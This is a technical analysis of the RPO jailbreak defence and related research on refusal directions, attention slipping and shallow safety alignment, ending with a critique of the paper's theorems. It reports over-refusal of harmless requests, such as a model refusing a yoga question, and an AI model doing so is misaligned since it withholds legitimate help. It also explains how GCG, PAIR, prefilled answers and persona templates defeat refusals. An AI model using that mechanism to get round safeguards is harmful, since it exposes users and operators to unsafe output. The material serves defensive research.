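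This isn't necessarily a mistake. With A against the GCG suffix, the target refusal has a probability of about 12% and the target compliant opening about 14%, so other outputs make up the remaining 74%. If those outputs are mostly confused text, A is the better defence, since the attacker's best chance of getting the compliant opening is 17% with A and 41% with B. If they mostly comply with different wording, A fails against the GCG suffix 88% of the time. Neither loss distinguishes these two cases, so somebody has to read the answers.

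Adversarial loss can also be misleading when comparing different kinds of attack. GCG optimises the probability of a particular compliant opening, whereas a role-play template may get the model to open in the voice of its persona and then comply in full. If the search scores both attacks against the same standard opening, GCG will look stronger than it is and the template weaker. The defence would then train mostly on GCG, because its target wording matches the opening used for scoring.

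Selecting the prompt with the highest safe loss instead would restore the single loss of adversarial training. But a prompt that merely confuses the model also has a high safe loss, so the search would use the suffix's limited length to replace harmless nonsense with refusals. Selecting by adversarial loss at least keeps the search on prompts that could benefit an attacker. A judge that scores complete answers would be closer to what the operator cares about, but it provides no gradient and requires the model to write out each answer.

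### The steps of the algorithm

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of fixed length $l$ and repeats the following steps $T$ times.

1. Append the current suffix to each of the $m$ training requests.
2. At every $R$-th step, apply or regenerate the jailbreaks with the suffix in place, compute the adversarial loss of each, and keep the one with the lowest loss for each request. At all other steps, leave the chosen jailbreaks as they are.
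3. Compute the safe loss on all the jailbroken prompts, together with its gradient at each position in the suffix.
4. For each position, list the $k$ tokens that, according to the gradient, would lower the safe loss most.
5. Draw $B$ candidates at random from these lists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token replaced.
6. Run the model on every candidate with every jailbroken prompt, and add up the exact safe losses.
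7. Make the candidate with the lowest total the new suffix.

Steps 3 to 7 come from GCG, except that the target is a refusal instead of a compliant opening. Zhou and colleagues describe the selection in step 2 as their main technical contribution to the attack side of the procedure. They compute the adversarial loss with the current suffix in the prompt, so that the suffix is always optimised against the attack that works best against it. This keeps it from specialising in stopping a single jailbreak.

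Step 2 depends on the kind of attack. A handwritten template needs no search, because the program only inserts the request. For GCG, the program runs several iterations within a fixed budget. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues optimised three GCG suffixes beforehand, made each a separate option in the selection, and kept improving them as the defensive suffix changed. With three written jailbreaks, this gave the program six options for each request.

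The algorithm follows the nested formula only loosely. In the formula, each candidate suffix is evaluated on the attack that is strongest against it. The algorithm instead finds the strongest attack against the current suffix, then compares many candidates on that attack until the next selection. In the invented example, a search that starts from B first selects the role-play template. A has the lower safe loss on that template, so the search chooses A if it is among the candidates. At the next selection, the search switches to the rewording, on which A is again better. It settles on A without training against the GCG suffix.

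With real data this is less likely, because the program selects a jailbreak separately for each request. Different attacks may be selected for different requests, so the suffix is usually optimised against a mixture of attacks at once. The mixture can still leave out an attack that comes second on every request.

RPO also differs from the version of GCG that produces one suffix for many requests. RPO's algorithm includes every request from the start, while Zou and colleagues begin with one request and add another each time the suffix succeeds on all the current ones.

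In the final step, the best of the $B$ candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the total loss can rise from one step to the next. This can help, because a search that accepted only improvements would stop at the first string that no sampled replacement improves. But the run may end on a worse suffix than one it found earlier, and the earlier one is lost unless the program keeps a record.

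### Why the gradient only produces a shortlist

The simplest way to improve a suffix would be to try every possible replacement of one token and keep the best. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens has about 640,000 such replacements. Testing each one on 25 requests would take about 16 million runs of the model per step.

Gradients make it possible to estimate all these replacements at once. The model represents each token by a vector of numbers, which it looks up in a table. One can write the token at position $i$ as a list $e_i$ with one entry per word in the vocabulary, where the entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the table gives the token's vector. The loss is then a smooth function of $e_i$, and its gradient

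$$g_i = \nabla_{e_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{safe}}_j$$

has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. If the loss were a straight line, the effect would be exactly

$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

Since $g_{i,a}$ is the same for every replacement at that position, the program only has to find the tokens with the lowest $g_{i,b}$. One gradient calculation per request covers every position and the whole vocabulary.

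But the loss is not linear, and a gradient describes only how it responds to a tiny change in the input. A token can't change by a tiny amount, because anything between $a$ and $b$, such as a list with 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, corresponds to no token. The replacement goes all the way from $a$ to $b$, and the loss may curve in between.

Suppose the current loss is 3.0. For one replacement, the gradient predicts a loss of 1.0, but the measured loss is 3.4 because the loss falls at first and then rises steeply. For another, the gradient predicts 2.6 and the measured loss is 2.1. A program that relied only on the gradient would choose the first replacement and make the suffix worse. Running the model on both shows that the second is better. The search therefore uses the gradient to discard the hundreds of thousands of tokens that look unpromising, then uses the exact losses to choose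 among the rest.

With $k = 256$ and 20 positions, the shortlist contains 5,120 replacements, and running them all would still take too much compute. The final version of RPO draws 64 of them uniformly at random, so each has about a 1.2% chance of being in the batch, whether the gradient ranks it first or 256th. This makes sense if the gradient is reliable for finding tokens worth trying but not for ranking them.

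Each step changes at most one token, so 500 steps allow an average of 25 changes per position. A pair of tokens that works well only together is hard to reach, because the program has to accept a worse suffix after changing the first token.

### The settings of the two versions

Zhou and colleagues changed several settings between the preprint and the NeurIPS paper. The last three rows of this table come from multiplying values in the other rows, assuming the program draws one batch per step and scores it on every request.

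| Setting | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Model used in the search | Starling-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| Suffix length | 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Steps ($T$) | 500 | 500 |
| Batch size ($B$) | 256 | 64 |
| Shortlist per position ($k$) | 256 | 256 |
| Selection interval ($R$) | 10 steps | 50 steps |
| Training requests | 25 from AdvBench | 25 from AdvBench |
| Attacks | GCG, a set of manipulative instructions, two kinds of role-play | GCG, PAIR, handwritten templates |
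| Rounds of attack selection | 50 | 10 |
| Candidate suffixes scored | 128,000 | 32,000 |
| Prompt evaluations | 3.2 million | 800,000 |

The final version reduced the computation needed for its search by testing a quarter as many candidates and updating the attacks a fifth as often. Zhou and colleagues say they select attacks only at intervals because of the computation required. A longer interval gives the suffix more time to specialise in the current jailbreaks before the attacker responds, which the selection step was meant to prevent. The effect of the interval cannot be isolated from the published settings, because the final version also used a new model, a smaller batch and different attacks.

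In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that the exact choice of jailbreaks made little difference as long as the training set included several GCG suffixes and some written jailbreaks. They also tested a longer defensive suffix on Llama-2-7B. The strongest written attack in the training set succeeded on 22% of new requests with a 20-token suffix and on 10% with a 40-token suffix. The longer suffix gives the search more tokens to optimise, but it adds 20 tokens to every prompt. They still kept 20 tokens in the final version.

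The choice of Llama-2-7B as the training model is a little surprising. In the preprint, a suffix that Zhou and colleagues optimised directly on Llama-2-7B protected that model no better than one they optimised on Starling-7B. The strongest written attack succeeded 22% of the time with the Llama-2 suffix and 16% with the Starling suffix. They suggest that Llama-2 already resisted some of the training attacks, which may have made the suffix less effective. If the model is already very likely to refuse a jailbroken prompt, the safe loss is close to zero and the search has little to improve.

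The same concern applies to the final version, because two of its three kinds of training attack, PAIR and GCG, almost never succeeded against an undefended Llama-2 in tests by Chao and colleagues. Failed attacks can still provide some training signal, because if the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.8, the suffix can still raise that probability. But a model with weaker safety training would probably provide a stronger signal.

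### How much of the search space RPO covers

The number of possible suffixes is enormous. With 32,000 choices at each of 20 positions, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ strings, or about $10^{90}$. The final version of RPO scores at most 32,000 of them. Scoring each on all 25 requests gives

$$500 \times 64 \times 25 = 800{,}000$$

prompt evaluations. The result is therefore a suffix that works well enough, and there is no reason to think that it is the best one. It also seems likely that useful suffixes are fairly common, at least in the regions to which the gradient leads, since a search this small could hardly find a rare one.

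The figure of 800,000 depends on how one reads the published algorithm, because its loop nesting is ambiguous. The loop that draws the batch appears inside the loop over suffix positions. If the program drew a new batch of 64 for each of the 20 positions, the total would be 16 million. The suffix update also appears inside the loop over requests. If the program repeated the update for each of the 25 requests, the total would be 20 million. If it did both, the total would be 400 million.

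The accompanying text supports the smallest figure. It describes a single draw of $B$ candidates from the combined shortlists for all positions, in the same words that Zou and colleagues use for GCG. In their paper, the batch size is the total number of candidates evaluated per iteration.

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, and its speed allows a rough check of these figures. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 2.8 trillion for a 200-token prompt. At half its maximum speed, an A100 could evaluate roughly 55 such prompts per second. At that rate, 800,000 prompts would take about four hours, 20 million about four days, and 400 million nearly three months. The largest figure is therefore very unlikely, but this doesn't rule out the middle ones.

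These totals exclude the compute for generating attacks, which could easily exceed everything else. GCG takes about 256,000 evaluations per suffix, so running it in full for all 25 requests at each of the 10 selections would take about 64 million, 80 times as many as the search for the defensive suffix. The fixed budget in step 2 keeps RPO practical to run, but it also means that RPO trains the suffix against attacks developed in far less time than a determined attacker would take.

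Zhou and colleagues argued for optimising a prompt partly because generating attacks makes adversarial training of a language model take too much computation. Their method also has to generate attacks, but it doesn't retrain the model, and it needs relatively few attacks because it uses only 25 requests and updates the jailbreaks ten times.

"Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks" also says that optimising an RPO suffix takes about one-eighth as much computation as optimising a GCG suffix. The difference in batch size, 512 for GCG and 64 for RPO, could account for all of this reduction if both searches use the same number of steps and requests. With 25 requests, GCG would take 6.4 million evaluations and RPO would take 800,000.

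An attacker who wants an answer to only one request uses 256,000 evaluations to search for a GCG suffix, about a third of the operator's 800,000. But the operator's search produces a string that goes into every later conversation, while the attacker may have to start again for the next request. Neither search takes much computation. At the speed estimated above, the attacker needs an hour or two on one graphics processor and the operator needs an afternoon.

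### Where the suffix sits

In use, the defensive suffix comes after the user's input. Zhou and colleagues describe it as part of the system prompt, although a system prompt normally comes first. They mean that the operator adds it and the user can't remove it or write anything after it.

The position matters because a language model of this kind processes each token using only the text up to that point. A defensive suffix can therefore interact with the whole jailbreak, and it is among the last things the model processes before answering. A defensive prefix affects how the model processes the user's text, but the attacker's words come after it and can counteract it.

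During training, the order is less clear. Zhou and colleagues say they add the current suffix to the original request and then apply the jailbreak. For a role-play template, that would put both the request and the suffix inside the template, possibly with more of the template after them. For GCG, the attacker's tokens would come after the defensive ones. In both cases the attacker's text could come last, which is impossible when the defence is in use.

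The formula for the safe loss suggests another order. It adds the suffix to the end of a prompt to which the program has already appended it, so under a literal reading the suffix would appear twice. The algorithm also never removes the old suffix before appending a new one, so a program that followed it literally would add 20 tokens at every step. After 500 steps, each prompt would be 10,000 tokens longer, which is more than twice the length Llama-2 can process. The published algorithm is evidently a sketch that omits some implementation details.

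A sensible interpretation is that the copy inside the request lets the attack adapt to the defence, and that the program optimises the copy at the end. The search would then improve the suffix in the position where the operator will use it. If the program instead optimised the copy inside the jailbreak, the suffix would have to keep working when moved elsewhere in the prompt. A meaningless string may be more sensitive to such a move than an English sentence, since its effect probably depends more on the tokens around it.

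Chat models use special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer. If the operator puts the suffix inside the user's message, the model cannot tell that somebody else wrote it. A failure example in the NeurIPS paper suggests that the model can mistake the defensive suffix for the user's own words. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, the model first remarked that the latter part of the message seemed to contain a typing error or some confusion, then gave a correct explanation.

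## Why a short string can bring refusal back

Zhou and colleagues explain RPO's success by a tendency the model already has. Safety training makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests, a jailbreak suppresses that tendency, and the suffix strengthens it again. On this account, 20 tokens can be enough because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Zhou and colleagues infer this from RPO's test results and did not examine the inside of any model.

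### What the test results show

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* attributes the search's need for relatively little computation to the model's natural tendency to refuse, although the smaller batch size could account for the whole saving over GCG. The search also used Llama-2-7B, which already resisted nearly all of the training attacks. Its speed therefore shows that refusals are easy to reinforce when they are already very probable, but they may be harder to restore in a model that a jailbreak has defeated.

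The suffix also works on models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4. This could be because the models share a tendency to refuse, or because the added text disturbs attack prompts that the attacker prepared without it. GCG suffixes are fragile, so disturbance could explain why GCG's success rate fell to 0% on all six models. It is less likely to explain the result for PAIR, whose prompts are readable and whose success rate on Vicuna fell from 82% to 16%. Testing a random string of the same length would help to separate the two explanations, but the results in the NeurIPS paper include no such comparison.

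The handwritten template still succeeded on 70% of requests against the defended Vicuna, down from 79%. This weakness seems to have more to do with the template than with Vicuna, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive to the suffix. On the same model, the same suffix cut PAIR's success rate by four-fifths and stopped GCG altogether. On Qwen-1.5-14B, which they count among the safety-trained models, the template's success rate fell only from 58% to 45%.

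The researchers' best evidence is that they saw no unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, which surprised them because the search had used only harmful ones. A string that simply forced a refusal would do so for every request, so the suffix probably relies on a distinction the model already makes. However, they looked for unnecessary refusals in general tests of conversation and knowledge, where few questions resemble a harmful request.

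### Recognising harm and refusing it

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. Researchers treat this list as a point in space, where a "direction" is a pattern of change in the numbers. Some directions correspond to changes in the model's behaviour.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used these points to test two explanations of why safety prompts work. A prompt might help a model recognise that a request is harmful, or the model might already recognise this and need the prompt only to make it refuse. The researchers wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two sets had almost the same average length. They gave the questions to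 eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, with no safety prompt and with three handwritten ones, and compared the hidden states of the last input token.

Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the models refused more often, but did not noticeably separate them further. Llama-2's official safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions that OpenChat-3.5 complied with from 67% to 12%. Llama-2 itself complied with none of them even without the prompt, but the prompt raised the share of harmless questions it refused from 4% to 21%.

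*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. With a reminder to be responsible, the larger version blocked 47% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 30%, but answered 92% of harmless ones, down from 96%. The paper calls this a "safety shift", as distinct from an improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

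Both studies support the idea that added text strengthens refusal, but they also suggest that it does so for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which fits poorly with the absence of unnecessary refusals under RPO. Both studies also used handwritten prompts. Zheng and colleagues analysed only plain questions, whereas a jailbreak might make the harm harder to recognise.

### Tuning a prompt along the refusal direction

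Zheng and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called directed representation optimisation (DRO). It adjusts a soft prompt to move the model's representations of harmful questions towards refusal and those of harmless questions away from it.

They first reduce each hidden state $x$ to four numbers, $g(x)$, which capture most of the variation between their groups of questions. A logistic regression on how often the model refused then gives the refusal direction $w_r$. The soft prompt $\theta$ starts as the vectors of a handwritten safety prompt. For each question, the movement along the refusal direction is

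$$\Delta = w_r^{\top}\big(g(x_\theta) - g(x_0)\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the hidden state with the original prompt and $x_\theta$ the one with the tuned prompt. The refusal term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $l$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With no movement, the loss is 0.69 for either kind of question. If $\Delta$ is 2, it falls to 0.13 for a harmful question and rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. A second term of the same form keeps harmful and harmless questions apart, and a third penalises changes outside the four dimensions, to protect the quality of ordinary answers. Unlike RPO, DRO needs neither jailbreaks nor a target refusal, and it trains on harmless questions too.

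Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. The figures are averages over the eight models, on two sets of harmful requests that DRO had not trained on.

| Safety prompt | Compliance on MaliciousInstruct | Compliance on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% |
| Handwritten | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| DRO without the refusal term | 7.8% | 10.0% |
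| DRO without the recognition term | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Almost all of the improvement depends on moving questions along the refusal direction. Training the prompt to separate harmful from harmless questions achieves little by itself, as expected if the models could already distinguish them. Refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, so a prompt doesn't have to shift everything towards refusal if its training objective includes harmless requests.

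DRO also helped against GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-2 without the defence. Average compliance was 54.1% with no prompt, 13.3% with the handwritten prompt and 3.1% with DRO. Tuning a soft prompt in the usual way, on example answers, reduced the average to 9.4% but raised Llama-2's own rate from 2% to 27%, so a learned prompt can also weaken refusal.

It is uncertain how far this applies to RPO, which can only swap whole tokens. DRO works through adjustments too small to reproduce by swapping tokens. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each tuned vector with the nearest real token, 18 of their 24 prompts reverted to their exact original text.

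### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went further and changed the activations themselves. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

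They computed this at each layer for each template token between the instruction and the answer, then chose the vector that controlled refusal best. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

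Arditi and colleagues also examined an attack suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the attack suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present with no suffix and with the random one, but the attack suffix reduced it to about the level seen for harmless instructions. They stress that this result covers one model and one suffix. Still, it shows that a short string can weaken the refusal direction in a way that random text doesn't, and a defensive suffix may be able to strengthen it.

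An RPO suffix can restore refusal only for harmful requests if some sign of the harm survives the jailbreak. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. According to *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. The suffix sits between the two, which is a good place for a string that has to turn recognition of harm into refusal, although nobody chose the position for this reason.

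Two findings cast doubt on the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama-2-7B. Attacks then succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but on only 22.6% with Llama-2's default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. On Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording alone explains the gap between the models. Still, the system prompt brought back much of Llama-2's refusal after they had removed the direction, so prompt text must be able to act through something else as well.

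### The opening words

Zou and colleagues assumed, when they designed GCG, that a model which begins to comply will probably continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training itself makes this true. They compared chat models with their "base" versions, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. Given a harmful request $x$ and the first part of a harmful answer, they measured

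$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the $k$-th token and grows as they diverge. For Llama and Gemma models, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening words of a refusal are enough to make a base model refuse. On 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned from internet text how a refusal continues.

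This explains why RPO can target only the opening words of a refusal. An operator who controls how the model picks its tokens can protect the opening more directly. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes methods that do this for the first two or the first five tokens. Operators who control only the text can use a suffix to protect the opening indirectly.

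The opening of an answer matters just as much to an attacker. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as that start grew longer. But the harmfulness signal doesn't disappear once a model starts to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, in the middle of an answer, makes harmful and harmless content easy to distinguish in the activations. A generic token such as a line break works far less well. So a short fixed string can bring out the signal mid-answer if the operator can insert it there, whereas an RPO suffix comes only before the answer.

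### Attention to the request

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) examines how the refusal signal gets lost. A language model computes each new token from earlier ones, using attention weights that add up to one. Hu, Chen and Ho add up the weights on the harmful request just before the answer begins, then divide this sum by its value when the request is given alone. They ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 AdvBench requests against each of four models from 2023 and 2024. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end.

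Any added text takes some attention away from the request, but the attack suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Hu and colleagues found the same for AutoDAN and for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. When they replaced parts of the attack text with a filler token, attention to the request recovered and fewer attacks succeeded.

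Lost attention might still be a by-product of a successful attack rather than its cause. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) partly tests this. Across 350 GCG suffixes and 30 instructions, the suffixes that worked on more instructions captured more attention, even in attempts that the model refused.

Hu and colleagues also built a defence that sharpens the attention weights so that they concentrate on fewer tokens. They expect it to help if the attention lands on the harmful request, because this triggers a refusal, and also if it lands on the attacker's text, because the model then cannot clearly identify what to answer. The defence's success is weak support for their explanation, since they would have predicted it in either case.

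### What this predicts for a defensive suffix

No published study seems to have compared a model's activations with and without an RPO suffix. The closest is by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, who optimise text against an internal measure on Gemma 3, a small open model. They compare the activation just before the answer with a safety instruction, $A_{\text{safe}}$, and without it, $A_{\text{clean}}$:

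$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}} \rangle}{\|A_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

If the instruction changes nothing, $\lambda$ is 1. One of Dherin and colleagues' methods uses a GCG-style search to find a suffix for the instruction that raises $\lambda$ on harmful requests and keeps it near 1 on harmless ones. They report that shifting the balance between these aims generally reduces either successful attacks or over-refusal at the expense of the other, though some settings reduce both. But an instruction unrelated to safety could also change $\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ doesn't show that the suffix strengthens refusal. They note the method's resemblance to RPO and leave a comparison to future work.

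Based on the other studies, if a suffix turns recognised harm into refusal, it should work against jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal intact, such as a role-play built around an openly harmful request. When the request looks harmless to the model, for instance after the attacker has divided it into innocent parts, the suffix has no signal to strengthen and should fail.

If refusal depends on the opening words of the model's answer, a defensive suffix should fail whenever the attacker controls those words. Some services let users write the start of the answer, which then comes after the suffix. A jailbreak template can also dictate how the answer must begin, or ask for two answers so that the model can refuse in the first and still comply in the second. The template whose success RPO barely reduced on Vicuna and Qwen told the model to start with a persona's name and never apologise.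 That result fits this prediction better than it fits the idea that Vicuna was unresponsive to RPO.

The work on attention suggests that a suffix competes with the attacker's text for the model's attention as the answer begins. A 20-token suffix should therefore become less effective as the attack gets longer, because it competes with more tokens. The suffix could work by drawing attention back to the request or to itself. If it draws attention to itself, refusal would depend less on what the user asked, and the model would refuse more harmless requests.

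These accounts also differ on whether a suffix could protect a model that never learned to refuse. If a suffix only strengthens an existing tendency to refuse, it should have no effect on such a model. But Qi and colleagues found that base models continued a refusal properly once they had started one, which suggests a suffix could work if it made them likely to start refusing, and only for harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models with little safety training still separated harmful from harmless questions, and that safety prompts reduced compliance most in those models, which had the most room to improve, but they did not test base models. In a base model, a suffix would most likely produce refusals but also cause the model to refuse some harmless requests.

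Researchers could test much of this by repeating Arditi and colleagues' experiment on jailbroken requests with a defensive suffix added. If the suffix restores the refusal direction and a random string doesn't, Zhou and colleagues are probably right about the mechanism. If the model still refuses after the researchers erase that direction, the suffix must also work in some other way.

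## Does the mathematics guarantee protection against unseen attacks?

Zhou and colleagues support RPO with a mathematical argument as well as experiments. They claim that optimising their objective guarantees better robustness, even on instructions and attacks not used in the search. Such a guarantee would help operators, who can test a suffix only against attacks that already exist.

The two propositions, lemma and theorem in the November 2024 version of the paper, which carries the NeurIPS imprint, don't guarantee protection against unseen attacks. Proposition 3.3 and Theorem 3.4, which deal with new attacks, are false as stated. Proposition 3.1 and Lemma 3.2 concern the best possible suffix, which the search may not find.

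### What the theory measures

In their theoretical analysis, Zhou and colleagues replace the two losses of the nested objective with a single reward $R$ between 0 and 1, which is high when the model's answer matches human preferences. The attacker tries to lower the reward and the defence tries to raise it. This is a minimax problem, unlike the algorithm's own objective, so the theoretical results concern a different problem from the one the search solves.

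Let $\tau$ be the attacker that the search trains against. For a request $x$, let $r_\tau(x)$ be the lowest reward this attacker can reach on the undefended model, and $r_\tau(x, s)$ the lowest it can reach with suffix $s$ in place. The natural reading of the improvement that RPO brings on $n$ training requests is

$$D_X(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\max_s r_\tau(x_j, s) - r_\tau(x_j)\Big]$$

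The published definition differs from this in two ways. First, it contains no suffix. Its maximum and minimum both range over the attacker's rewritings of the prompt, so nothing is left to maximise over and the improvement is always exactly zero. Second, it adds up the rewards without dividing by $n$. The paper defines the ASR as one minus this sum, so 25 requests with a reward of 0.9 each would have an ASR of −21.5. The formula above corrects both slips.

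Another problem is that the maximum is inside the sum, so each request gets the suffix that suits it best, whereas RPO produces one suffix for all requests.

Let $D_P$ be the expected improvement on a new request from the same source, and let $\zeta$ be an attacker that the search did not use. The four results cover every combination of old and new requests with old and new attackers.

| Result | Requests | Attacker | Claim in plain words |
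|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.1 | Training | Training | The suffix does not make the model less safe |
| Lemma 3.2 | New | Training | The improvement on the training requests is probably close to the improvement on new ones |
| Proposition 3.3 | Training | New | The improvement is at least as large against a new attacker |
| Theorem 3.4 | New | New | The improvement carries over to new requests and a new attacker together, apart from a small error |

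### The best suffix and the one that RPO finds

Proposition 3.1 is the inequality $D_X(\tau) \ge 0$. Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that RPO is certain to reduce the ASR, although the inequality also allows for no change. In the paper's checklist, they affirm that every result has a complete and correct proof, but the appendix contains none for this one. A proof would take one line if the operator could also choose to add nothing, since the best of several options can't be worse than any one of them. RPO always adds 20 tokens, but this gap is minor because at least one of the $10^{90}$ possible strings is very likely to be no worse than adding nothing.

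A more important limitation is that the proposition is about the best possible string, while the search scores at most 32,000 strings and may not end on the best of them. The search also lowers the safe loss, which does not necessarily raise the reward. The algorithm could therefore return a suffix that makes the model less safe. Something similar happened when Zheng and colleagues tuned a soft prompt in the usual way and Llama-2 became more compliant under GCG.

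An operator can get the guarantee in the proposition by running the training attacks with and without the suffix, and discarding the suffix if it doesn't help. The guarantee then holds for the actual suffix, on those attack prompts and those 25 requests.

### From 25 requests to all the others

Lemma 3.2 limits the chance that the training requests give too favourable a picture:

$$P\big(D_X(\tau) - D_P(\tau) \ge \epsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

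The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, provided that no single draw moves the average much. Here, exchanging one request for another moves the average by at most $1/n$. (It could move the published sum by as much as 1, so the proof needs the division by $n$ that the definition omits.)

The corrected lemma is true if every request gets its own best suffix, because each request's improvement then depends on that request alone. But even this version gives little assurance with 25 requests. The bound on the probability of an error of 0.1 is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. An operator who wants 95% confidence has to allow for an error of 0.24.

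RPO fits a single suffix to the same 25 requests on which $D_X$ measures the improvement. Changing one request may change the suffix, and with it the results on the other 24, so the step that limits the effect of one request to $1/n$ fails.

A fitted suffix can appear much more effective than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every candidate suffix makes the model refuse exactly half of all jailbroken requests in the long run. If an operator tries 32,000 candidates on 25 requests, and the candidates' results are independent of one another, there is a 92% chance that at least one produces 22 or more refusals. The operator would then see a refusal rate of at least 88% for a suffix whose true rate is 50%. Real candidates often differ by a single token and give similar results, so luck plays a smaller part, but the lemma does not account for it.

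The standard remedy is a union bound, which requires the measurement to be accurate for every possible suffix at once. It then doesn't matter which one the search picks. Let $A(s)$ be the true ASR of a fixed attack against suffix $s$, $\hat{A}(s)$ its ASR on the $n$ training requests, and $N$ the number of possible suffixes:

$$P\big(A(s) - \hat{A}(s) \ge \epsilon \text{ for some } s\big) \le N e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

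With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, $N = 32{,}000^{20}$ and its natural logarithm is about 207. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2\epsilon^2} \approx \frac{207.5 + 3.0}{0.02} \approx 10{,}500$$

training requests. With 25, the same formula allows an error of about 2, which is useless for a rate that can't exceed 1. It is tempting to count only the 32,000 strings that the search scores, which would bring the requirement down to about 670 requests. That count isn't valid, because the training requests themselves determine, through the gradient, which strings the search scores.

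None of this is evidence that the suffix fails on new requests. A search can generalise far better than a union bound suggests, and tests on new requests can show whether this one does.

### A new attacker

Proposition 3.3 is meant to cover attacks that the search did not use:

$$D_X(\zeta) \ge D_X(\tau) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big[r_\zeta(x_j) < r_\tau(x_j)\big]$$

The last term is the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger, meaning it reaches a lower reward on the undefended model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a suffix optimised against a strong attacker stays effective against a weaker one but may be less effective against a stronger one.

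The trouble starts with how they define the improvement against the new attacker. With the same repairs as before, it is

$$D_X(\zeta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\max_s r_\tau(x_j, s) - r_\zeta(x_j)\Big]$$

The first term still contains the old attacker, $\tau$, so the formula compares the defended model under the training attack with the undefended model under the new attack. An operator wants to know how the defended model performs under the new attack, which the formula does not measure.

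Two invented cases, each with a single request, show the consequences.

| Reward | Weaker new attack | Stronger new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, training attack | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Undefended model, new attack | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Defended model, training attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defended model, new attack | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Improvement as the paper defines it | 0.4 | 0.9 |
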